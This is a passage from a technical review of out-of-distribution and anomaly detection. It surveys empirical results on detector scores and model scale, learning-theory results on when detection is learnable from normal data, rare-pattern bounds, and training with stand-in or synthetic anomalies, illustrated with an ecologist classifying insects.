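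Scores based on logits have a different problem, because they tend to mark an input as OOD when the classifier is uncertain about its label. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so they are ID by definition, but a classifier is often uncertain which label to give them. When Li and colleagues tested how well these scores separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

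The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about an OOD input. A maximum softmax probability threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images, averaged over 14 networks and three OOD datasets. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in about a quarter of the texture images they inspected, including a zebra in a "striped" picture, so the classifier was right to be confident in some of these cases. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' main examples, their report that all the logit-based scores were close to chance on pictures of striped textures.

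An example from language raises a similar doubt. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on sentences from image captions, which it had not trained on. The detectors accepted at least 95% of these sentences, which is no better than guessing. But the task and the possible answers were the same as in training, so this is a covariate shift, and many users would want the model to accept these sentences.

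Combining the two kinds of score doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, which helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on the other datasets. They also criticise outlier exposure and adding an "unseen" class, both of which depend on how closely the training examples resemble later anomalies.

### Does disagreement between models help?

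Many researchers have tried to solve the problem with epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited data. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and compare their predictions p₁, …, p_M. If H is entropy and p̄ is the average prediction, then

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + I,

where I measures how much the networks disagree. This is the epistemic part. Suppose that every network gives an ambiguous stonefly a probability of 50% for each of two species. The total entropy is 1 bit and I is zero. Now suppose that half of the networks are certain that a leaf belongs to one species and the other half are certain that it belongs to the other. The total entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. Flagging inputs with a high I would therefore catch the leaf and accept the stonefly, which the softmax score can't do.

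Li and colleagues object that this disagreement disappears as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of insects, the networks would all end up with the same parameters and classify the leaf the same way, although the leaf would still not be an insect. They tested this with a model that estimates the uncertainty in its last layer. As they trained it on more pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting OOD inputs and became more like an ordinary network.

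This argument assumes that enough ID data will determine all the parameters, which is reasonable for the single linear layer they tested. A large network may have many parameter settings that give the same answers for every insect but different answers for leaves. More insects would not rule out any of these settings, so some disagreement about leaves could remain. But the networks a designer trains are not guaranteed to differ in this way, so the remedy is still unreliable.

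### Better classifiers and larger models

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how strongly better classifiers tend to be better detectors, a pattern that had puzzled Dietterich. On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting novel ones was 0.95. Among different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for novel classes similar in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

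They then used this pattern to improve the simplest detector by training its classifiers for longer, on more varied distortions of the pictures, and using the maximum logit as the score. This raised the AUROC by an average of 15.6 points over published results for the softmax baseline, and from 57.7% to 83.0% on one dataset. The best specialised method, trained with the same care, performed almost identically on average. Some of the apparent progress in detector design had therefore come from training the classifiers better.

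On CIFAR-10, again with six known and four novel classes, their maximum logit reached 93.6%. Garrepalli's oracle reached 90.5% with a weaker classifier, even though it used labelled anomalies. The two groups used different networks and amounts of training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier doesn't have to discard as much information as Garrepalli's did.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. More accurate models should tend to be better calibrated, and they expect a calibrated model to have low confidence on novel objects. But calibration concerns only inputs from the training distribution, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cars and trucks and still classify every dog as a truck with 100% confidence. The familiarity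 hypothesis is a more plausible explanation. According to this hypothesis, better classifiers have more specific features, which fewer novel objects activate.

Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis. They trained a classifier on 100 bird species and divided the novel species by how many labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, they shared with the known ones. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% for the species with less overlap and 79.3% for those with more. An ecologist could use a written guide to insect species to make the same comparison and predict roughly which unknown species the detector will miss, before anyone has photographed them.

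The correlation between accuracy and detection performance weakens for the best models. When Li and colleagues tested 54 networks, the softmax score's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more and depended more on the pretraining data. Some of the best results came from networks whose pretraining data included the supposedly unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues found the same problem with a transformer that outperformed the trend.

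This overlap is a flaw in a benchmark but may be an advantage for a user, and it is part of Dietterich's case for large pretrained models. Dietterich argues that a model trained on all available data can represent most of the known world. A one-wheeled electric skateboard would still be new to a self-driving car's classifier, but the model should have features that separate it from bicycles and pedestrians. Li and colleagues' own figures partly support this, because the largest DINOv2 model did much better than a ResNet-50 but was still a poor detector. On ImageNet-OOD, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the maximum logit accepted 80% of OOD images for the ResNet-50 and 45% for the DINOv2 model.

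Designers can also look for unused information in a network's earlier layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested several large vision models and found that single earlier layers rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores from three to six layers worked better, especially for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The paper's CLIP detector compares a photograph with a short caption for each known class. Averaging across layers raised its mean AUROC on two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet from 68.1% to 75.7%. This only brought CLIP level with the oldest baseline, the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which scores 76.0% on the same two datasets in OpenOOD v1.5.

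The gains also depended on the model. A larger version of CLIP improved only from 91.66% to 91.70% on four other datasets, and transformers trained as ordinary classifiers hardly improved. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD data, by picking the combination whose scores on ID images are most concentrated. But random combinations did about as well on average, though less consistently. The earlier layers do contain extra signal in some models, but the selection rule doesn't explain which layers have it.

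### When richer features hide anomalies

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) argues that a model can also represent too many attributes. Suppose the normal data are photographs of birds and the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. A detector needs to represent beak length, but a rich model also represents species, pose, background and many other attributes that vary among normal birds. A detector that measures how unusual a bird is overall will add up all this variation, and the beak will make little difference to the total.

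Irrelevant attributes can make an anomaly much harder to detect. Suppose a model represents d independent attributes, each following a standard normal distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the average bird. The anomalous birds have beaks that are three standard deviations longer on average, with the same variance as normal beaks, and are otherwise normal. If beak length is the only attribute, the AUROC is 0.97. With 100 attributes it falls to about 0.67, and with 1,000 to about 0.56. Hoshen cites a similar result in which the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. He concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, and that no single model can therefore suit every task.

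The maximum logit partly avoids this problem because each class gives weight to only some features. But training sets those weights to tell the known birds apart, so beak length may have little weight if it doesn't help distinguish them.

So far, richer models have helped more than they have hurt. Hoshen himself credits them with most of the rise in accuracy on one CIFAR-10 benchmark, from around 65% to nearly 99% in five years. His argument concerns designers who keep adding attributes without knowing which ones matter. His solution is to use knowledge of the task. For security video, he and a colleague assumed that anomalies would involve unusual objects, speeds or human poses, and measured only those. This simple detector had the best results on three popular datasets. An ecologist searching for an unknown species knows less about what to look for, which is why Hoshen regards scientific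 discovery as the hardest case.

The "Invisible Gorilla" study by Anthony and colleagues shows that a detector can also give too little weight to the attribute that matters. In tests on photographs of skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks, which are similar in color to the lesions, than for black ones.

To check the cause, the researchers trained networks on chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect. This is good evidence that which part of the image the classifier relies on affects what the detector catches.

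On real skin photographs, changing from similar to dissimilar colours reduced the AUROC by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based on the network's confidence. Some detectors that don't use the classifier also had large drops, so the classifier can't be the whole explanation. Anthony and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as CLIP because those models had probably been trained on these images or similar ones.

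Anthony and colleagues propose that differences in colour mostly move the features in directions where the training features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight, so even a large change of colour adds little to the distance. Their evidence is a moderate correlation of 0.47 between how much the features vary along a direction and how strongly that direction reflects ink colour. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap between colours for several methods. They found these directions using photographs of colour charts and then tested the correction on ink, so the correction carried over to a new kind of object. But they needed OOD examples sorted by colour to find the directions, and a designer would first have to suspect that colour was the problem.

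## Can detection be learned from normal data alone?

A designer who can't guess what the anomalies will look like has only normal data to learn from. Learning theory covers how much data an algorithm needs to find a good rule, and when no amount is enough. Its results for detectors are mostly discouraging, but the proofs also identify assumptions that make the problem solvable.

### What it means to learn a detector

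The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm receives random labelled examples and picks a rule from a fixed set, called the hypothesis class. The class is PAC learnable if, for any error margin ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples is enough for the algorithm to come within ε of the lowest error rate in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples have. A class of rules that sort inputs into two groups is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "accept lengths between a and b" can divide two insects of different lengths in all four ways. They can't accept the shortest and longest of three insects while rejecting the middle one, so their VC dimension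 is 2.

The PAC guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution. Fang and colleagues extend the definition to detectors by considering a family of pairs, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. The algorithm gets samples from the ID distribution of one pair and nothing from its OOD distribution. Its detector then faces a mixture in which a share π of the inputs are OOD, and its risk is

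risk = (1 − π) × ID error + π × OOD error.

With a single known class, the ID error is the false-alarm rate and the OOD error is the share of anomalies the detector misses. Detection is learnable for the family if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in its hypothesis class as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

### Why overlap breaks the definition

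The training data contain no information about π, so the algorithm must produce the same detector whether 1% or 50% of future inputs are anomalies. To be nearly the best at every π, the detector needs nearly the lowest possible ID error and nearly the lowest possible OOD error at the same time. Fang and colleagues express this as a linear condition:

lowest risk = (1 − π) × lowest ID error + π × lowest OOD error.

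They prove that detection can't be learned unless this equation holds. With one known class, the right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything causes no false alarms and flagging everything causes no misses. The left-hand side is zero only if a single detector avoids both mistakes, which is impossible when the two distributions overlap. In the ecologist's first stream, where the new species is two standard deviations longer, the best detector at π = 50% flags insects longer than 1 and misclassifies 16% of all insects. The family of all possible pairs of distributions includes overlapping pairs like this one, so detection can't be learned for that family unless the hypothesis class is trivial.

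This is less serious than it sounds, because the ecologist in that example lacked only the base rate, which affects only the threshold. The ecologist knew both distributions and could work out the best detector for any base rate. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best cutoff is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 3.3 at 1%. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the algorithm know π, and point out that detection can then be learnable even for some families with overlap.

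Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π, and this theorem is harder to dismiss. If two OOD distributions can accompany the same ID distribution, an algorithm can succeed only if the best AUROC against a mixture of them equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. In the ecologist's two streams, the best AUROCs were 0.921 and 0.705, which average 0.813. Reaching 0.813 against an equal mixture would require one score that is best in both streams, but length is best in one and closeness to the average length is best in the other. The algorithm fails here because it has no information about what the anomalies are like.

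### Separated distributions

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the normal and anomalous distributions don't overlap. It isn't learnable for the family of all such pairs of distributions if the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

Such a class can't represent every boundary a detector might need. Suppose the detector can accept only a single range of lengths, the known insects measure 0 to 1 or 2 to 3, and the new species measures 1.2 to 1.8. No range avoids both false alarms and misses, though some avoid one or the other, so the linear condition fails again. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension too.

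For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, Fang and colleagues find that some network size makes detection learnable for all separated pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, an algorithm can memorise. It accepts every input it saw in training and flags the rest, so it never misses an anomaly. If there are M possible inputs, its expected false-alarm rate after n samples is below M/(2.718n). With 1,000 possible inputs, about 7,400 samples bring the rate down to 5%. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so memorising is no practical help there.

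Fang and colleagues present this theorem as support for the softmax and energy scores, since it holds for networks with either score. But it applies equally to both, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It also guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and that algorithm may be nothing like ordinary training.

Restricting the family of possible distributions gives more useful results. If the family contains only finitely many ID distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a **compatibility condition** holds. For each ID distribution, a single rule must come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error, whichever OOD distribution accompanies it. The learner then only has to identify which ID distribution the training data came from. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the condition, which requires already knowing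 that a single detector can handle all the anomalies that might accompany each kind of normal data.

Detection is also learnable for families in which the ID and OOD inputs together fill the whole input space, with a density that is nowhere very low, if a sufficiently simple hypothesis class contains a perfect detector. This is because a region without training examples must belong to the anomalies. The reasoning is less convincing for photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures.

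Because of these theorems, Fang and colleagues don't expect one detector to work in every setting. They don't establish when near-OOD detection is feasible, since near-OOD inputs may overlap with the training data.

### How much data does a known gap require?

Detection becomes much easier in principle if every anomaly is more than a known distance from every possible normal input. Suppose the lengths of known insects are uniform between 0 and 1, and every new species is more than 0.1 away from that range. A detector that accepts an insect as known only if its length is within 0.1 of some training example can't miss a new species, so its only possible errors are false alarms.

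To find how many examples are needed, we can divide the range into ten cells of width 0.1. If every cell contains a training example, the detector accepts every known insect. A given cell is empty after n samples with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the probability that at least one cell is empty is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 51. An ecologist with 51 insects therefore has at least a 95% chance of getting a detector that makes no mistakes.

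Now suppose there are ten independent measurements, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the distance between two insects is the largest difference in any measurement. There are then 10¹⁰ cells, and the same argument requires about 2.6 × 10¹¹ samples. Collecting them at one insect per second would take more than 8,000 years.

Most users don't need a detector that accepts every known insect, but allowing some false alarms doesn't make the method practical. Each training example covers at most 0.2¹⁰ of the space, about one ten-millionth, so even a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 29 million samples.

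The number of samples needed depends more on how many cells the data occupy than on how many measurements there are. If all ten measurements rise and fall together, the known insects lie along a diagonal line and occupy only ten cells, so 51 samples are again enough. This is one reason a detector might work well on real data that have thousands of dimensions but vary in only a few ways.

Garov and Chaudhuri use the same kind of argument without assuming that the data are uniform. Leaving a cell empty causes few false alarms if few normal inputs fall there. By their argument, 1,060 samples are enough with ten cells to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5% with 95% probability, however the lengths are distributed between 0 and 1.

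### Learning without a fixed sample size

Detection is **uniformly** learnable if the designer can use ε and δ to calculate in advance a sample size that is sufficient for every pair in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri add a weaker notion. Detection is **non-uniformly** learnable if an algorithm that determines when to stop sampling can meet the same standard of accuracy. The algorithm must always stop eventually, but the number of samples it draws may depend on the distribution.

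An ecologist could work with this weaker guarantee if the assumptions rule out misses, because false alarms can be measured. The ecologist would keep adding training insects until the detector passed a test on known insects it hadn't been trained on. If the detector flags none of 59 such insects, the ecologist can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. Repeated testing would require a stricter standard, since a bad detector might eventually pass by luck.

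Garov and Chaudhuri also propose a general recipe, the **maximal zero-OOD-risk procedure**. The detector rejects any input that could be OOD under at least one pair in the family that could have produced the training data. It never misses an anomaly if the true pair belongs to the family, but it is useful only if false alarms become rare as the data accumulate. When the gap is known, the procedure gives the rule from the insect example, which accepts anything close enough to a training example.

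Their results for five sets of assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
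| No overlap, the ID region is convex, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

Detection can fail even when known insects and the new species don't overlap in length. Suppose known insects have every length between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and all members of the new species have the same length, somewhere in that gap. If the gap is narrow enough, the training data will almost certainly look the same as if there were no gap, so the algorithm can't tell where the gap is.

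Let r be the algorithm's worst expected risk over all such cases. If the detector accepts a given length with probability a, its risk is at least πa when the new species has that length, so a can be at most r/π. This holds for every length, so the detector accepts at most a share r/π of the known insects. It rejects the rest, and these false alarms make r at least (1 − π)(1 − r/π), which simplifies to r ≥ π(1 − π). At a base rate of 1%, this is 0.99%. Accepting everything has a risk of 1%, so the best worst-case guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

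The cell argument provides a sample size only if the ID region has a maximum width. Without that limit, known insects could form any number of separate clusters, and no sample size fixed in advance would be large enough to cover them all.

**Smooth densities.** A density is smooth here if it changes by at most C·d^γ between any two points a distance d apart, where C and γ are known (this is called Hölder continuity). If the OOD density is smooth, it must be close to zero near ID inputs, so the detector can safely accept small regions around the training examples. If the ID density is smooth, it must be close to zero near OOD inputs, so the detector should accept only regions where it estimates a high ID density.

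A smooth OOD density therefore leads to a distance score, and a smooth ID density to a density score. Few other theories connect an assumption to a choice of score so directly. These smoothness assumptions also don't require a gap, so they cover some cases of near OOD. But the designer can't measure the smoothness of the OOD density from normal data, and by the cell argument, detection in many dimensions again requires enormous samples.

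**A convex ID region.** A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID region is convex, the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training examples. With length as the only measurement, it accepts everything between the shortest and longest insects in the training data. If length varies continuously, the next known insect falls outside that range with probability 2/(n + 1) after n samples, or about 0.2% after 1,000. In two dimensions, however, nearly all the known insects might lie exactly on a circle. The hull of any finite number of points on the circle leaves out almost all of the circle, so false alarms never become rare.

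If the in-distribution (ID) data lies in a convex region and has a density, it can't all lie on a circle, because a circle has zero thickness. As the training sample grows, its convex hull eventually covers nearly all the ID data. But most of the data could still lie in an arbitrarily thin ring, so no fixed sample size works for every distribution.

### Why a finite VC dimension is not enough

In ordinary classification, a simple hypothesis class guarantees learnability. An example adapted from Garov and Chaudhuri shows why this fails for detection. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. One of them is the anomaly, and normal inputs are equally likely to be any of the others. The hypothesis class consists of the rules "accept every number except m". No such rule can reject two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1.

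After 999 samples, at least 1,001 numbers have not appeared, and the anomaly is one of them. A detector that flags every unseen number raises a false alarm on at least half of the normal inputs, while one that accepts them all misses the anomaly. More samples would help, but if the family contains ranges of every size, no fixed number of samples is enough for all of them.

This also bears on a conjecture in the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' paper. As Garov and Chaudhuri state it, detection is learnable if the hypothesis class is learnable in the ordinary sense and, for each pair of ID and OOD distributions, contains a rule that is nearly the best on both ID and OOD inputs. They refute it with a class of rules that each accept every length between 0 and 1 except one. Their condition is weaker than full compatibility, which requires one such rule to work for all the OOD distributions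 that share an ID distribution, and no rule in the lengths example does. But the example with whole numbers is fully compatible, because each ID distribution has only one possible anomaly, so the conjecture fails even under the stronger condition.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that detection with one known class can be viewed as learning from positive examples only, which computer scientists have studied for decades. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) describes an exact criterion for when a class of rules is uniformly learnable from positive examples, if the algorithm may choose rules from outside the class. Any k rules from the class can be combined into one that accepts an input only if all k accept it. The original class is learnable exactly when the VC dimension of these combined rules stays below some fixed limit, however large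 k is.

The criterion fits a cautious detector, which accepts an input only if every rule consistent with the data accepts it. Intersecting several ranges of lengths gives another range, so the VC dimension stays at 2 and the class is learnable. Intersecting k rules of the form "accept every number except m" gives a rule that rejects any k numbers the designer chooses, so the VC dimension grows without limit as k increases.

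Even a single straight boundary between normal and anomalous inputs, one of the simplest rules in machine learning, fails the test when there are two or more measurements. An algorithm with labelled anomalies could learn where to put the boundary, but one with only normal data can't be sure which side of the data the anomalies are on.

Normal examples cannot show that a detector accepts too much. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the same difficulty in Gold's 1967 theory of language learning, where a learner who hears only correct sentences and guesses too broad a language never hears a counterexample. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to false output from chatbots. In its model, learning to detect such output from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying the language in Gold's theory, but it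 is always possible eventually if the learner also gets labelled incorrect statements.

Letting the algorithm ask questions doesn't always help. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) considers algorithms that can also choose inputs and ask whether they are normal. A class of rules is still not learnable if there are infinitely many inputs and the class contains the rule "accept everything" and every rule that rejects just one input. Even if every answer is correct, the algorithm might never ask about the one anomalous input.

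Standard mathematics can't answer some of the remaining questions. According to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), learnability is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, if the algorithm must choose a rule from the original class and can't use randomness. This matters little to an engineer, who can use randomness and rules from outside the class.

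### Redefining the anomaly as a rare pattern

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016) get positive results in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*. They started from a different question, why many anomaly detectors need surprisingly little data. The error of a standard density estimation method shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of measurements per sample. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one measurement, 11 times with ten and 11,600 times with 50. Yet Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2020) report in *Advances in Anomaly Detection* that many detectors learn what they can from 500 to 2,000 examples.

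Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that these detectors don't need the density at every point, only the probabilities of certain patterns. A pattern h is a region of the input space, such as "longer than 10 mm and narrower than 2 mm". Let P(h) be the probability that an input from the data distribution falls in the region, and let U(h) be its probability under a reference distribution, usually a uniform one. The pattern's normalised frequency is

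f(h) = P(h) / U(h).

A pattern is rare if f(h) is at most τ, and an input is an anomaly if it matches at least one rare pattern. Dividing by U(h) keeps small regions from counting as rare merely because they are small.

The algorithm estimates f(h) from the training data and flags an input if any pattern it matches has an estimated frequency of at most τ + ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must flag every input that matches a pattern with f(h) ≤ τ and accept every input whose patterns all have f(h) > τ + ε. It can treat inputs in between either way. For a finite set of patterns, a sufficient sample size is

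N = [2 / (ε²u²)] × log(2 × number of patterns / δ),

where u is the smallest U(h) of any pattern.

Suppose an ecologist divides each of ten measurements into ten equal ranges and uses the 100 ranges as patterns. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the detector must flag any insect with a measurement in a range that contains at most 1% of the data, and accept any insect whose measurements all fall in ranges that contain more than 5%. About 10,400 samples guarantee this with 95% probability, compared with 2.6 × 10¹¹ in the covering example.

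The ecologist needs fewer samples because each pattern uses a single measurement. If the patterns were the 10¹⁰ ten-dimensional cells instead, u would be 10⁻¹⁰ and the formula would give about 3 × 10²² samples. Siddiqui and colleagues leave u out of the summary form of their bound, which makes the result look less dependent on the patterns than it is. However, patterns based on single measurements miss unusual combinations. If long insects are normally wide, a long, narrow one is unusual even if its length and width are each ordinary. To detect it, the ecologist would need patterns that combine length and width.

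For infinite sets of patterns, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of patterns. With d measurements, it is d + 1 for regions on one side of a flat boundary and 2d for boxes, so it grows linearly with d. A finite VC dimension is enough because the algorithm only has to estimate how often patterns occur in the data it samples, and no longer has to guess where unseen anomalies are.

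Siddiqui and colleagues tested their theory with Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random values of random measurements until it has isolated each point. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. The researchers used the boxes formed by these splits as patterns for their own, simpler score. On three datasets with 9, 10 and 50 measurements per sample, both detectors came close to their final AUROC after around 1,024 samples, and the number of measurements made little difference. The simpler score was at least competitive with Isolation Forest on two datasets and slightly worse on the third.

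The same experiments showed that redefining the anomaly can make detection worse. Siddiqui and colleagues had taken ordinary classification datasets and labelled whole classes as anomalies, so an anomaly didn't have to be rare in any particular measurement. On one dataset, patterns based on a single split worked better than more complex ones, even with the most training data. On another, a score that averaged pattern frequencies got steadily worse as the training set grew. They think that more accurate estimates moved the score further from what counted as an anomaly in that dataset.

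The theory therefore guarantees that the algorithm finds rare patterns, but the designer has to justify expecting the anomalies to match them. The designer can at least inspect the patterns, and each alarm is explained by the rare pattern that caused it. Dietterich and colleagues add that the theory doesn't yet cover patterns chosen using the same data used to estimate their frequencies.

### What do worst-case theorems mean for practice?

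The impossibility theorems require one algorithm to succeed on every pair in a family, including pairs that occur only in proofs, such as the one where a new species fits exactly into an invisible gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. They also propose studying the average risk over a family instead of the worst-case risk. This is reasonable, but it requires another assumption about the anomalies, which is how likely each pair is.

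Part of the success of existing detectors may also come from information that the theorems exclude. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers often set a detector's parameters using a separate set of OOD examples. These detectors have not learned from normal data alone, so their results don't contradict the theorems. Mondal and colleagues propose a way to tune detectors using only the network's training data. When detectors had many parameters, it consistently beat simpler methods that were also limited to the training data, and it did about as well as those methods when detectors had few.

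The problem's properties also seem to matter more than the algorithm. Dietterich's group made 25,685 test sets from 19 public datasets, varying how common, difficult and clustered the anomalies were. The original dataset and the frequency of anomalies explained more of the variation in results than the choice of detector did.

The result about a known gap is probably the most useful of these to an engineer, because it gives a meaning to the threshold of a nearest-neighbour detector. A detector that flags everything more than 0.1 from the closest training example will catch all anomalies if they are all more than 0.1 from the normal data. Designers can use normal data to check the false-alarm rate at that distance, but not to check whether the anomalies are far enough away.

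The gap must also exist in the features that the detector uses. Li and colleagues' network gave dogs and cats almost the same features, so the gap had disappeared before any detector could compute a distance. More pictures of cats would not by themselves restore it.

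## How much do examples of anomalies help?

A designer can't learn from normal data alone where the anomalies lie, so many designers also use examples of some kind. An ecologist could train a detector against pictures of unrelated objects, add an unsorted catch from the stream, or pay an entomologist to pick out new species. What can be proved about the detector depends heavily on which kind of examples the ecologist has.

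### Stand-in anomalies

Outlier exposure, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes it, adds a term for stand-in OOD data to the usual training loss:

loss = average loss on ID inputs + c × average outlier loss on stand-in inputs,

where c is a weight. For a classifier, the outlier loss is usually −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K, which is lowest when all K classes have the same probability. Suppose a network with 54 classes gives a leaf a 90% probability of being one species and splits the rest evenly. The outlier loss is 6.16. It would fall to 3.99 if every species had a probability of 1/54, so training on leaves makes the network unsure about them, and the softmax score can then flag them.

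The stand-ins don't overlap with the OOD data used for testing. The 2018 paper reports experimental evidence that what the network learns from the stand-ins carries over to new distributions, but nothing in the loss guarantees this.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using other small photographs as stand-ins for anomalies. It improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by over 10% on images with a covariate shift. This makes sense, because a network that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar pictures may also be unsure about a blurry photograph of a stonefly.

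A designer can instead give the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The network had clearly learned to detect inputs that resemble its examples rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. This is a harsh test, though, because two classes of examples are very few.

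### What synthetic anomalies guarantee

Designers can also generate anomalies at random. Steinwart and colleagues showed that separating normal data from samples of a known distribution μ is equivalent to finding the region where the density h of normal data relative to μ exceeds a threshold ρ. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to neural networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). It uses a uniform μ, so the synthetic anomalies are random points spread over the whole input space.

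Their theorem limits the excess error, meaning how much more often the network confuses normal and synthetic data than the best possible classifier would. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most

C × log(4/δ) × [(log n\*)³ × log(max(n, n′)) / n\*]^(γ(κ+1) / (d + γ(κ+2))).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of normal samples, n′ is the number of synthetic anomalies, and n\* is the smaller of the two.
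- d is the number of measurements per input.
- γ describes how smooth the normal density is, with larger values for smoother densities.
- κ describes how rare close calls are. The share of inputs whose probability of being normal is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^κ.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, n′ or δ.

Because the bound depends mainly on the size of the smaller set, Zhou and colleagues recommend generating at least as many synthetic anomalies as there are normal samples. Earlier designers had little guidance in choosing this ratio. One tried a small range of ratios and used 30 to 60 times as many synthetic anomalies as normal samples.

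The bound shrinks very slowly when there are many measurements. With γ = κ = 1, and ignoring the logarithms, halving it takes 5.7 times as much data for two measurements and 91 times as much for ten. One of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, NSL-KDD, has 119 measurements for each network connection. With that many, going from a single sample to all 53,875 normal training samples would reduce the bound by only 16%. No method can have a substantially better rate in the worst case, so the data in the experiments must have been easier than the worst case. The theorem also applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss, which training may not find. In the experiments, training failed to converge until the researchers made their networks shallower.

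A second theorem shows that, as the data grow, the region the network accepts as normal approaches the true one, where h exceeds ρ. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that the synthetic anomalies don't need to resemble real ones, because a network that has learned the boundary of normal behaviour can flag whatever lies outside it.

This is true with unlimited data, except for real anomalies inside the normal region, which even a perfect boundary would miss. With limited data, the distribution of the real anomalies matters. The theorem measures the mismatch between the two regions by D, the share of synthetic anomalies that fall in it. If real anomalies are nowhere more than B times as dense as synthetic ones, the imperfect boundary adds at most B × D to the share of real anomalies that the network misses. But if all the real anomalies lie in the upper half of the range of each of the 119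 measurements, B is at least 2¹¹⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁵, and the guarantee is useless unless D is almost zero.

### Adding a few known anomalies

Even if the designer has some real anomalies, training on them without synthetic ones can make the detector miss other kinds of anomalies. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If the only sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, a classifier will treat very low blood pressure as a sign of health.

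The ecologist's first stream has the same problem. A classifier that learns to separate the known insects from a longer species approximates the likelihood ratio exp(2x − 2). For an insect four standard deviations shorter than average, the ratio is 0.00005, so the classifier would give it a very low anomaly score, although only one known insect in about 32,000 is that short. Now suppose half of the training anomalies are synthetic, with lengths spread evenly between −10 and 10. The ratio for the short insect rises to 187, and the detector flags it.

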